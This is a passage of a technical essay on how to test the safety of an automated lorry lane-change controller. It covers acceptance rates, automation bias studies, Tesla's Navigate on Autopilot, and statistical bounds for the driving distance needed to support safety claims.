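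Drivers can explain their refusals better than sensors can. They may have seen a car about to cut in, or been leaving at the next exit. But if drivers have to enter a reason on the display after every refusal, refusing becomes more work than accepting, and the acceptance rate rises. The company should instead ask drivers for their reasons at the next stop, and ask about a random sample of acceptances too. It also has to assure drivers that refusing will not count against them, since drivers who expect a complaint from the depot have another reason to accept.

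A driver may accept a suggestion and then abandon the manoeuvre, or return to the original lane a few seconds later. The log should include these reversals, because the acceptance was probably a mistake. It should also include the time between the acceptance and the lorry crossing the lane line. The invented drivers do their own steering, so a driver can accept a dangerous suggestion, wait four seconds for a van to pass, and then change lanes safely. If the log left out the delay, it would show an accepted suggestion followed by a good outcome, and the controller would be credited with a lane change that was safe because the driver waited.

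Finally, the log should include the outcome of each suggestion that drivers carried out, such as whether the car behind braked hard.

### What a 92% acceptance rate can hide

Reviewers in the invented company rate all 40,000 suggestions and find 200 dangerous ones. Drivers refused 120 of these and carried out the other 80 in the gap that the controller had chosen:

| | Accepted | Not accepted | Total |
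|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe suggestions** | 36,720 | 3,080 | 39,800 |
| **Dangerous suggestions** | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| **Total** | 36,800 | 3,200 | 40,000 |

Drivers therefore refused 60% of the dangerous suggestions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 67%. The threshold sheet requires at least 90%, so the company fails, and it has to investigate automation bias before it runs any supervisor test. (Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough.)

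The overall acceptance rate doesn't show how many dangerous lane changes followed, because dangerous suggestions are too small a share of the total to affect it much. If only 20 suggestions had been dangerous, rather than 200, and drivers had refused 12 of them, 8 dangerous lane changes would have followed instead of 80, and the rate could still have been exactly 92%. If drivers had accepted all 200 dangerous suggestions, the rate would have risen only to 92.3%.

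The shadow review gives a rough check on the figure of 200. Its reviewers' findings implied that 35 to 41 of the controller's 4,000 lane changes, or about 1%, were dangerous. At that rate, 40,000 suggestions would include 350 to 410 dangerous ones. The company should find out whether its display filters out some bad suggestions or its reviewers have missed some.

Suppose the company moves the controller to supervised control anyway, and the same 200 dangerous lane changes come up. The lorries now make each one unless a supervisor stops it. If supervisors cancel only 80 in time, the lorries make 120 dangerous lane changes, 50% more than in advisory mode, even though the software is the same.

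### Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot

In April 2019, Tesla took a step much like the one the invented company is considering. Its Navigate on Autopilot feature followed a route along motorways and suggested lane changes, which the car made only after the driver confirmed them with the indicator stalk. Tesla's *Introducing a More Seamless Navigate on Autopilot* (2019), published on 3 April, announced that drivers could now turn off the confirmation. The car would then change lanes by itself after a visual alert and an optional chime or steering wheel vibration.

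To support the change, the company said that drivers had travelled more than 66 million miles with the feature and that their cars had "successfully executed" more than 9 million suggested lane changes. Drivers in internal testing and an early-access programme had also covered more than half a million miles with the confirmation turned off.

Drivers had approved all 9 million lane changes. Tesla did not publish the number of suggestions that drivers refused, so the acceptance rate is unknown. It would be 90% if drivers had refused 1 million suggestions, and 50% if they had refused 9 million. Tesla also did not define "successfully", so the count could include lane changes that made another car brake hard.

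The half-million miles are more relevant, because the cars were changing lanes without approval. At the earlier average of one lane change every 7.3 miles, that distance would include about 68,000 lane changes. But people who volunteer to try new features may watch them more closely than later customers do, and Tesla's own testers almost certainly did.

Tesla had evidence beyond these totals. It wrote that its team consistently reviewed data from moments when drivers took over, and had found that "when used properly" both versions offered "comparable levels of safety". This is the right kind of comparison, because drivers would otherwise have used the older version. Tesla also made the change optional, required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and let them cancel a lane change before it began, which kept part of the protection that confirmation had provided.

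Nobody outside Tesla could check the comparison, though, because the company didn't give the number of takeovers for either version, the rate per lane change, or a rule for deciding which takeovers had prevented something dangerous. By specifying "when used properly", Tesla also excluded inattentive drivers, who are the most likely to be harmed by removing a confirmation step.

Seven weeks later, on 22 May, the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports published its own test results in *Tesla's Automatic Lane Changing Requires Significant Driver Intervention* (2019), which called the feature "far less competent than a human driver". In the tests, it cut off other cars and overtook in ways that several law enforcement representatives said broke state laws. The driver often had to prevent it from making poor decisions. Jake Fisher, the organisation's senior director of auto testing, said the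 car did not appear to react to other vehicles' brake lights or indicators. His colleague David Friedman called for manufacturers to publish validated evidence of safety before selling such systems. Tesla replied in an email to CNN that drivers had safely driven millions of miles with the feature and that future updates would improve it.

The two assessments don't necessarily contradict each other. Consumer Reports compared the feature with a human driver, while Tesla compared it with an earlier version of the feature. If both versions made the same poor choices and drivers stopped them equally often, both claims could be true. Consumer Reports' announcement doesn't give the number of lane changes or miles, and testers looking for faults may notice more of them than an ordinary driver would. Even so, the test found the kind of behaviour that a total of executed lane changes can't show, because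 the total leaves out bad manoeuvres that drivers refuse or prevent.

Later data suggest that drivers are also selective about when they use automatic lane changes. *Characterizing the use of Tesla's Auto Lane Change Feature in Driver-Initiated Maneuvers* (2022) analysed 5,154 manual and automatic lane changes by 19 drivers over more than 691 hours. The drivers used Autopilot for most of their motorway driving but still made more lane changes manually than automatically. The automatic lane changes involved less braking and acceleration and varied less, which may mean that drivers kept the feature for a limited set of circumstances. If so, the lane changes were smooth partly because drivers chose when to use the feature, a choice they would give up if the car decided when to change lanes.

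### How often people follow bad advice

Researchers measure automation bias by planting errors in an aid's advice and counting how many people follow them. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students carried out simulated flight tasks. Half of the students had an automated aid, and they knew that it could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid gave a wrong instruction for six and did not report another six.

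On average, the students followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six. They didn't trust the aid blindly, since they estimated that about 82% of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94%. They also missed 2.4 of the six events that it failed to mention, compared with 0.2 for students without an aid. A lorry display can cause the same kind of omission if a driver used to prompts stays in a closing lane because no prompt appears. The acceptance rate wouldn't show this error because it covers only suggestions that the controller made.

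Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 without it. This is a fair argument for advice, probably for the lorries too, but a weaker one for supervised control, because a few badly timed lane changes can do more harm than many well-timed ones prevent.

Professionals also make these mistakes. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. By comparison, in a hypothetical example, a lorry driver sees about 199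 safe suggestions for every dangerous one.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about. The studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker bias or none. Lorry drivers are experts at changing lanes and would be in any crash themselves, so they may resist bad advice better than Skitka's students did.

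People can also reject advice too often. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and fake videos. When people's own judgement conflicted with AI advice, they mostly kept their own judgement, whether or not the advice was right. They adopted the advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own judgement in 80% of the cases where the advice was wrong.

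An experiment on steering ships suggests that people sometimes reject good advice because it goes against the usual rule. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes an earlier study in which participants followed an aid's advice to turn right, as the rules of navigation prefer, 89% of the time, but followed its advice to turn left only 63% of the time. When they rejected the advice to turn left, their ships passed dangerously closer to others. Some of the 3,080 safe suggestions that the lorry drivers did not accept may also have been unusual but better than the drivers' own choices.

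In two newer experiments by Pharmer and colleagues, the aid was wrong in 4 of 32 manoeuvres, and people's stated trust in it was only weakly related to how often they followed it. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for counting how often drivers accept bad suggestions.

### How time changes the answer

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, directly studied how drivers respond to a vehicle's suggestions. They first asked 315 people to rate the possible outcomes of three tasks: choosing a route, overtaking and avoiding a collision. Drivers in a simulator then heard a suggestion from an automated car and pressed a key to choose what to do. The researchers scored each set of choices using the ratings and the car's stated accuracy, and compared that score with the best one available.

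In the first simulator study, 54 drivers had unlimited time to respond and took 3.5 seconds on average. The car's stated accuracy was 60%, 90% or 99%. Drivers followed its suggestions more often as the stated accuracy rose, but always less often than that accuracy warranted. Their scores were about 15% below the best possible.

In the second, the car announced that it was 90% accurate, and another 54 drivers had 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to answer. The shortfall grew to 24% at 2.5 seconds, 38% at 1.5 and 49% at 0.5. One driver said, "I have no time to think but to press what I hear." With half a second to decide, drivers followed the car's suggestion more often when avoiding a collision, but in the overtaking task they more often chose not to overtake.

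For a lane-change display, a short time limit could therefore raise or lower the acceptance rate. Research on pathologists is similarly unsettled, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) concludes that the influence of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task. The invented company should look at its own response times and compare how drivers treated dangerous suggestions when they had two seconds to respond with how they treated them when they had eight.

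Unlike in a lorry cab, drivers in the simulator pressed keys instead of steering, the screen froze after each suggestion in the untimed study, and nobody learned whether a choice had led to a crash. Zhang and colleagues expect decisions on real roads to fall further short of the best choice, because real driving adds anxiety and mental load. That is plausible, but a real risk of injury could also make drivers check more carefully.

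### Separate rates for good and bad suggestions

The simplest improvement is to report separate acceptance rates for safe and dangerous suggestions. In the invented trial, drivers accepted 92.3% of the safe suggestions and 40% of the dangerous ones. The first rate shows how useful drivers found the display, and the second shows how well they protected themselves from its dangerous suggestions.

The company can combine the two into a measure of how well drivers tell safe suggestions from dangerous ones. Signal detection theory, which Berger and colleagues used to explain their results, separates this ability from a person's general willingness to take advice:

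*d′* = *z*(*R*_d) − *z*(*R*_s)

Here *R*_d is the share of dangerous suggestions that drivers do not accept, *R*_s is the share of safe suggestions they do not accept, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. If the two shares were equal, *d′* would be 0. In the invented trial, *R*_d is 60% and *R*_s is 7.7%, so *d′* is about 1.7.

Suppose a friendlier display then raises overall acceptance to 95%. Drivers now reject 4.7% of safe suggestions and 50% of dangerous ones. *d′* is still about 1.7, so drivers are no better at spotting danger, but they carry out 100 dangerous lane changes instead of 80. The company could easily present the new display as a success because overall acceptance rose.

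*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the system's overall verdict, while others also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications. The extra detail raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7% but lowered rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Participants had treated agreement between the two verdicts as proof that the advice was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement made this no more likely. Showing lorry drivers that "camera and radar agree" could have the same effect.

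Averages over all drivers can also mislead. Nearly a quarter of Skitka's students followed every wrong instruction, and a few lorry drivers who accept everything could account for many of the 80 dangerous lane changes. Once the controller moves to supervised control, each of these drivers would be its only supervisor. The company won't have enough dangerous suggestions per driver to rank individuals fairly, but it can check whether a few drivers account for most of the dangerous acceptances.

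### Recording the driver's own choice first

An acceptance doesn't show whether the driver was going to change lanes anyway. Researchers deal with this by asking for a decision before the advice appears and again afterwards. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four results that matter:

| First decision | Advice | The person keeps the first decision | The person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
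| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

The company can't ask a lorry driver for a decision before every suggestion on a busy motorway, but it can withhold a random tenth of the suggestions and log what the drivers do. This isn't dangerous, because the driver drives as if there were no display. If drivers change lanes in 65% of the cases where the suggestion is withheld and 92% of those where it is shown, the display accounts for the 27-percentage-point difference. This estimate is better than the one from the shadow logs because both groups of cases come from the same drivers and the same weeks.

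The company needs a simulator to study individual decisions. The simulator can pause the scene, ask the driver whether to change lanes, show the suggestion, and ask again. But drivers who have just committed to an answer may resist a contrary suggestion more than they would on the road, where the suggestion often arrives before they have thought about changing lanes. The company should therefore test some drivers without the first question and compare how often the two groups accept bad suggestions.

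### Planting faulty suggestions in a simulator

A better controller makes fewer mistakes, so there is less road data on how drivers handle them. If drivers refused 12 of 20 dangerous suggestions, their true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. A simulator can supply as many faulty suggestions as the company needs.

Deliberately dangerous suggestions must never be tested on a real road. If drivers accept 40% of them, planting 100 on motorways would cause about 40 dangerous lane changes and put other road users at risk who have not agreed to take part.

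In the invented test, 30 of the company's drivers each receive 40 suggestions, four of them dangerous, such as pulling out in front of a fast car that is partly hidden by spray. The drivers know that the controller can be wrong but not when. For the 120 planted suggestions, the results are:

| Driver's own choice beforehand | Cases | Accepted the dangerous suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 100 | 28 |
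| Change lanes | 20 | 19 |
| **Total** | 120 | 47 |

Drivers accepted 39% of the planted suggestions, close to the 40% acceptance rate on the road. In 28 cases, the suggestion changed a correct decision into a dangerous one, which is automation bias in the strict sense. In another 19, the driver would have pulled out anyway, so a warning about automation bias would not have helped. Drivers in those cases needed a better view of the traffic behind or more practice at judging gaps in spray.

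For the other 28, Skitka's second experiment gives some idea of what works. In it, 144 students worked alone or in pairs and received six wrong instructions. Those who had learned about the typical errors people make with automated aids followed an average of 2.6 wrong instructions, against 3.8 after ordinary training. Telling students to verify everything, showing the word "Verify" on the screen, and adding a second crew member made no reliable difference. The invented company should therefore explain to drivers the errors people typically make with automated advice, ideally using its own recordings, before it adds another warning to the display.

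The next test needs new scenes and drivers who haven't seen the old ones. To support a refusal rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence, the drivers would have to refuse all 29 planted suggestions, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. If they accept one, the company needs more trials. Each of the 29 suggestions should go to a different driver, since the company can't infer much about the rest of the fleet from one careful driver's answers.

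Like the supervisor tests, this one needs a realistic rate of errors. In the first test, one suggestion in ten was dangerous, compared with only one in 200 on the road. The company can give each driver several ordinary sessions of good suggestions before planting a single bad one. Each result takes far longer to get, but the test comes closer to the situation that matters most, in which a driver who has been right to accept suggestions for weeks gets one they should refuse.

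## How much driving is enough

The invented company needed 29 refusals in a row to support a refusal rate of 90%. The same reasoning applies to distance. The rarer an event is, the further a fleet has to drive without one before its clean record is useful evidence. Calculating that distance is simple, but deciding which kilometres count towards it is harder.

### The bound for zero events

Suppose that events happen at a constant average rate of *λ* per km, independently of each other. The chance of driving *n* km without one is:

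*P*(no events) = e^(−*λn*)

Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

*λ* = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

A fleet that drives 1,000,000 km without an event can therefore claim a rate below 3 per million km, but not a rate of zero. If events do happen, a larger number replaces the 3:

| Events observed | Upper 95% limit on the rate |
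|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / *n* |
| 1 | 4.7 / *n* |
| 2 | 6.3 / *n* |
| 10 | 17.0 / *n* |

ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of intended functions, uses the same formula to turn an acceptable rate into a test distance. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, point out that the standard doesn't fix the confidence level, which makes a big difference. Asking for 99% confidence instead of 63% multiplies the distance by 4.6. (They print the lower figure as 67%, but the factor fits 63%.)

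A test that allows no events also often fails good systems. Suppose a fleet drives just far enough to show that its event rate is below some limit. If its true rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of finishing without an event. Even at a tenth of the limit, it fails about one time in four. A developer who expects a rate only somewhat below the limit should plan a longer test that allows a few events.

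### Where the 275 million miles come from

The best-known use of this bound is in *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's report for the US research organisation RAND. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Fully autonomous vehicles would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

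The zero-event test is the easiest version of the question. Estimating the same death rate to within 20% would take the fleet 8.8 billion miles. If the fleet really is 20% better than human drivers, it would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing this. Testing for more frequent events takes much less driving. The zero-event test takes 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

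The 275-million-mile figure depends on several choices, so it doesn't apply to every automated vehicle, though people often quote it as if it did. The benchmark is the death rate for all US motor vehicles on all roads. It includes motorcycles, whose death rate per mile is about 20 times the average, and leaving them out would lower the benchmark and raise the required distance. Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rate as exactly known, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. Their calculation uses only test driving and leaves out evidence from simulation, track tests or careful design. They conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety", which supports combining road tests with other evidence rather than giving them up.

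### Applying the bound to the lorries

Suppose the invented fleet had no serious events in its 2,000,000 km of shadow driving. The formula gives an upper limit of 3 / 2,000,000, or 1.5 serious events per million km. But this limit applies to the human drivers' rate, since they were driving. The company has 0 km of driving by the controller from which to calculate a limit for the controller's rate.

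Shadow kilometres can put an upper limit only on how often the controller makes dangerous choices in situations that drivers meet. The reviewers already used them for this in their estimate of 48.

The company therefore has to count automatic lane changes. In advisory mode, 40,000 suggestions led drivers to make 80 dangerous lane changes, a rate of 0.2%. Under supervised control, an automatic lane change counts as dangerous only if the supervisor fails to stop it in time. To show that the rate is lower under supervised control, the company needs about 1,500 automatic lane changes (3 / 0.002) with none dangerous, or about 2,370 if one is dangerous.

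In the shadow logs, the controller chose a lane change about once every 500 km. At that rate, collecting 1,500 lane changes would take 750,000 km of driving. A company with 20 lorries that each cover 10,000 km a month could realistically do this in nearly four months.

The 0.2% is also an estimate, based on 80 events, and the true share in advisory mode could be anywhere from about 0.16% to 0.25%. A company would need about 1,900 clean lane changes to beat the lower figure. Because the claim is per kilometre, the target has to be stricter than 0.2% if the controller changes lanes more often once it is driving.

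Suppose the fleet's lane changes injure someone once every 20 million km. To show that the controller does no worse, the same 20 lorries would have to drive 60 million km without such an injury, which would take 25 years.

### Using what the company knows beforehand

Before a trial starts, the company has some reason to believe that the controller is safe, or it would not put it on the road. Bayesian statistics can take this into account. An assessor describes their belief about the rate before the test (the prior), then uses the results to update it (the posterior). The usual method requires a complete curve, with a probability for every possible rate. Nobody has evidence that detailed, so people tend to choose a convenient curve. When the test produces few events or none, the choice of curve can determine the answer.

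*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is no higher than our engineering goal". The method then takes all the prior curves that fit this statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

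Write *θ* for the assessor's prior confidence that the rate is at or below the goal *ε*, and *p* for the higher rate that the test has to rule out. With no events in *n* km, the worst case puts a probability of *θ* on a rate of exactly *ε* and the rest on a rate just above *p*. These are the two rates that clean driving has the most difficulty telling apart. For very small rates, the confidence *c* that the true rate is no higher than *p* is then:

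*c* = *θ*e^(−*εn*) / (*θ*e^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pn*))

Solving for the distance gives:

*n* = ln[*c*(1 − *θ*) / ((1 − *c*)*θ*)] / (*p* − *ε*)

Zhao and colleagues applied their method to Kalra and Paddock's target, using a goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the goal is met needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the target is met, instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts out only 10% sure needs 476 million.

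For the lorries, *p* is 5 dangerous lane changes per million km. Suppose that the engineering goal is 1 per million:

| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean distance needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 187,000 km |
| 80% | 390,000 km |
| 50% | 736,000 km |
| No prior, 3 / *n* | 600,000 km |

The company would find it hard to justify even 50%, because its simulations didn't clearly meet the limit and drivers accepted 40% of the dangerous suggestions. It might have a stronger case if it added a simple, separate safeguard that blocks any lane change while the radar detects a vehicle alongside. Zhao and colleagues consider such systems a good source of prior confidence because engineers can verify them by conventional methods. But how much a safeguard helps depends on the errors that reach it, so the company would have to test it with this controller.

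The method also requires far more driving if a death occurs. In one of the paper's examples, the target is 4.12 deaths per billion miles and the assessor is again 90% sure that the vehicle meets the goal. The formula gives about 186 million miles if there are no deaths, and the paper gives 3.88 billion if there is one. The requirement rises because the worst-case prior now assumes that a vehicle that met the goal would be almost perfect, which makes a single death strong evidence that the vehicle does not meet it. Some will find this unreasonable, but the assessor can reduce the requirement only by giving evidence for a less extreme prior.

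Counting evidence twice, for example by using the supervised kilometres both to choose *θ* and as *n*, would make the result too optimistic. So would ignoring the possibility that the earlier safety analysis was wrong. In a talk, Strigini (2025) gave the example of an analysis that puts the chance of a mishap at 1 in 10 million per mission, but has a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the true figure is 1 in 100. The combined chance is then about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly such assessments can fail.

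### Extending a trial on the strength of its own record

A company deciding whether to run 20 lorries for another three months needs to know whether an injury in those three months is unlikely enough, not the injury rate over the controller's whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument for aircraft. Flight tests before certification might amount to only about 1,000 flights, while a successful aircraft type makes tens of millions. But certification requires confidence only in the first six months or so of a small fleet's operation, and those months then provide evidence for the next six, with more aircraft.

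Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, work out how far such an extension can go. In the simplest case, the assessor gives only *P*, their prior confidence that the system has no dangerous fault at all. If the fleet has driven some distance without a mishap, the chance that it will drive *k* times that distance again without one is at least:

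*R* = min over *x* of [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*^(*k*+1)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*]

Here *x*, between 0 and 1, is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the distance driven so far. A system with a large fault would probably have failed already, and one with a tiny fault will probably survive the next period too. The worst case is somewhere in between. For 95% confidence in the next period, the assessor needs these values of *P*:

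| Next distance as a multiple of the distance already driven | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

In the last row, the claim covers 100 times the distance already driven, so nearly all the confidence in it has to come from the prior rather than from the driving record.

No one should claim that a lane-change controller has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues say much the same of cars for general use, but for early trials they suggest approximating "no fault" as "a risk small enough to ignore over this distance". Suppose the invented company is 82% sure that supervised lane changes injure at most one person per 100 million km. Ten lorries then drive 300,000 km in three months, and nobody is injured. The company can now be 95% confident that nobody will be injured in the next 300,000 km. Thirty lorries would cover that distance in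 one month instead of three, so a company that triples its fleet has to review its evidence three times as often.

Bishop and colleagues show that if a fleet grows steadily from nothing, the period of confidence in calendar time is √(*k* + 1) − 1 times the time already elapsed. With *k* = 5, one clean year supports confidence for about another 17 months, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size.

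The argument has some weak points that a decision-maker should check:

- The first 300,000 km need a justification of their own, because with no record the formula gives only the prior 82%.
- The 95% applies to each extension separately. Seen from the beginning, the chance of an injury at some point could be as high as 18%, or slightly more with the approximation.
- The future has to resemble the past. Clean summer driving with volunteers says little about winter driving with agency staff.
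- One injury ends the argument in this form. The company can't just subtract it and carry on.

### Software updates

All these formulas assume that the rate stays constant, but a software update can change it. When the learning-based part of the software changes, Zhao and colleagues accept a constant rate only as a first approximation, and only if a separate safety system determines the overall risk. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can greatly change its behaviour.

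Developers often respond by pointing to an improving trend. Zhao and colleagues examined such a trend in 51 months of Waymo's reports, which contained 528 disengagements. They fitted several standard models of how software improves as engineers fix its faults. The models' predictions differed at first, and most were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. After the researchers corrected each model using its own past errors, the better ones predicted a typical distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. These predictions are useful for planning tests, but they can't establish that the newest version is safe, because the latest change may have broken the trend and the models won't reflect that until the next failure.

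After an update, the invented company can recover part of its evidence by running the new version on the old shadow recordings, if the sensors haven't changed, and having reviewers rate any new choices. It can't do this for supervised driving, because those recordings depend on the old version's decisions. If the company updates the software every two months, 20 lorries cover only 400,000 km with each version, short of the 750,000 km needed. It has to keep the same version throughout the trial or use more lorries.

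*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which the software stays the same but the conditions change. In its example, a vehicle moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. In the worst case consistent with that belief, 1,000 clean scenarios in winter replace only about 120 in summer, and further winter driving adds less and less. This is a reasonable compromise between counting all the old evidence and counting none. The paper leaves software updates to future work, so the company shouldn't apply the ratio of 1,000 to 120 to version 4.3.

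### Easy kilometres and clustered data

A trial can also give misleading results if its roads are easier than the ones the fleet will use. Suppose that 0.05% of the controller's lane changes are dangerous in light traffic and 0.5% in dense traffic. If 90% of the lane changes in the trial take place in light traffic, about 0.1% will be dangerous overall. If only 60% take place in light traffic in normal service, 0.23% will be dangerous, which is above the limit. Supervisors can cause the same problem if they switch the controller off whenever traffic builds up.

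The company can correct for this by weighting each kind of traffic by its share of normal service, as long as the trial includes enough of each. It could also choose harder routes so that dangerous events happen sooner, then weight the results to match normal service. Betschinske and colleagues looked for a road test that had reduced its required distance this way and found none. A route has too many features to weight reliably, and engineers may choose roads where failures happened by coincidence.

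The bound also assumes that events are independent, but lane changes come in clusters. If 15 drivers supervise 100 lane changes each, the company has 1,500 lane changes but only 15 supervisors, and those 15 may all be unusually careful. Survey statisticians use a rough correction:

Effective number = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *N* is the total, *m* is the number in each cluster, and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same cluster. If *ρ* is only 0.02, the 1,500 lane changes give as much information as about 500 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.2% to 0.6%. With 150 drivers making 10 lane changes each, the equivalent number would be about 1,270. The company therefore learns more from many drivers than from a few driving the same total distance.

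### Repeated looks at the results

The company can pass its test with 1,500 lane changes and none dangerous, or with 2,370 and one dangerous, but it has to choose which test to run in advance. Suppose instead that it stops at 1,500 if none were dangerous, continues to 2,370 if one was, and continues to 3,150 if two were. Each of these is a valid 95% test on its own, but together they give a fleet three chances to pass. If exactly 0.2% of a fleet's lane changes are dangerous, its probability of passing rises from 5% to 9.4%.

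Wald's sequential probability ratio test allows repeated looks at the data without this problem. It compares an unacceptable rate with a good one and stops when the evidence for either is strong enough. For the lorries, suppose the unacceptable rate of dangerous lane changes is 0.2% and the good rate is 0.05%, with a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable fleet and a 20% chance of failing a good one. The fleet passes after about 1,850 lane changes if none has been dangerous, and each dangerous one adds about 920 to the number required. It fails if two dangerous lane changes happen within the first 810.

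A pass therefore takes at least about 350 more lane changes than in the fixed test, but the company can check the results every day and doesn't have to start again after one bad lane change. Betschinske and colleagues also see being able to check results during the test as its main advantage, rather than a shorter minimum distance. They add that neither rate may be looser than the real limit. They found a published proposal that broke this rule, so it didn't guarantee that a system worse than the limit would usually fail.

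### Thin slices such as night rain

The threshold sheet requires a minimum distance in each slice of the domain. It allows the controller 50 dangerous choices per million km before the supervisor steps in, so even with no dangerous choices, the controller must drive 3 / 50 of a million km, or 60,000 km. If its true rate is 24 per million km, as the shadow review suggests, it would be lucky to drive that far without making one. For an 80% chance of passing, the company needs about 340,000 km in the slice, with at most 10 dangerous choices.

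Suppose that 20% of the shadow distance was in the dark and 10% in rain. The 400,000 km in the dark is comfortably enough. The 200,000 km in rain is enough to make a pass possible but not likely. If rain is equally common by day and night, only 40,000 km were both dark and rainy. Even with no dangerous choices in that distance, the upper limit on their rate would be 75 per million km.

The sheet lists darkness and rain separately, so the company could pass both with too little driving in rain at night. But wet roads at night combine glare, spray and poor visibility, and may well be worse than either condition alone. Dry daylight driving can't make up for the missing evidence, because the method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues works only if the new conditions are probably no worse than the old ones. The company should either collect more driving in rain at night or exclude those conditions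 from the domain. Four yes-or-no conditions already make 16 slices, so the company can't check every combination this way and has to choose the ones that matter most.

### Near misses and other substitutes for crashes

Counting something more frequent than injuries shortens the test. If *A* is the acceptable rate of injuries, the acceptable rate of dangerous lane changes is:

*R* = *A* / *P*(injury | dangerous lane change)

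Suppose that one dangerous lane change in 100 injures someone. An acceptable rate of one injury per 20 million km then corresponds to 5 dangerous lane changes per million km, and the distance needed falls from 60,000,000 km to 600,000 km. This reduction depends entirely on the one-in-100 figure. Betschinske and colleagues describe how ISO 21448 splits this probability into three parts: whether anyone is exposed to the danger, whether they can control it, and how severe the outcome is. They also report a warning that these parts may depend on the system, especially when it drives continuously and affects which situations it encounters. A figure from human drivers' near misses may therefore not apply to the controller.

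Zhao and colleagues call it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat disengagements per mile as a measure of safety, partly because doing so encourages companies to reduce disengagements instead of danger. Disengagements can also fall because supervisors have become less watchful.

The company should also record what kind of error each event was. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study software that decides whether to allow a planned manoeuvre or step in. This software can fail by stepping in needlessly or missing a real danger. They found that logs that record only "failure" can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

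Extreme value analysis uses the severity of near misses as well as their number. The company could calculate how hard the car behind had to brake after each lane change, keep the values above some threshold *u*, and fit a curve to them:

*P*(*X* > *x* | *X* > *u*) = (1 + *ξ*(*x* − *u*) / *σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

*σ* sets the spread of the values above the threshold, and *ξ* sets how quickly values become rarer as they get more extreme. Extending the curve to the point where braking can no longer prevent a crash gives an estimated crash rate, even if no crash has happened. Betschinske and colleagues describe work by Åsljung and others that did this with ordinary driving data. The estimates agreed with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than a zero-event test, but they depended heavily on which measure of danger the researchers chose.

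The invented figures below show another difficulty. In 20,000 lane changes, the car behind had to brake at more than 3 m/s² in 200 cases, and it can't brake harder than 7 m/s². The spread *σ* is 0.8 throughout:

| Value of *ξ* | Estimated crash rate |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 in 102,000 lane changes |
| 0 (the limiting case) | 1 in 15,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 5,800 |

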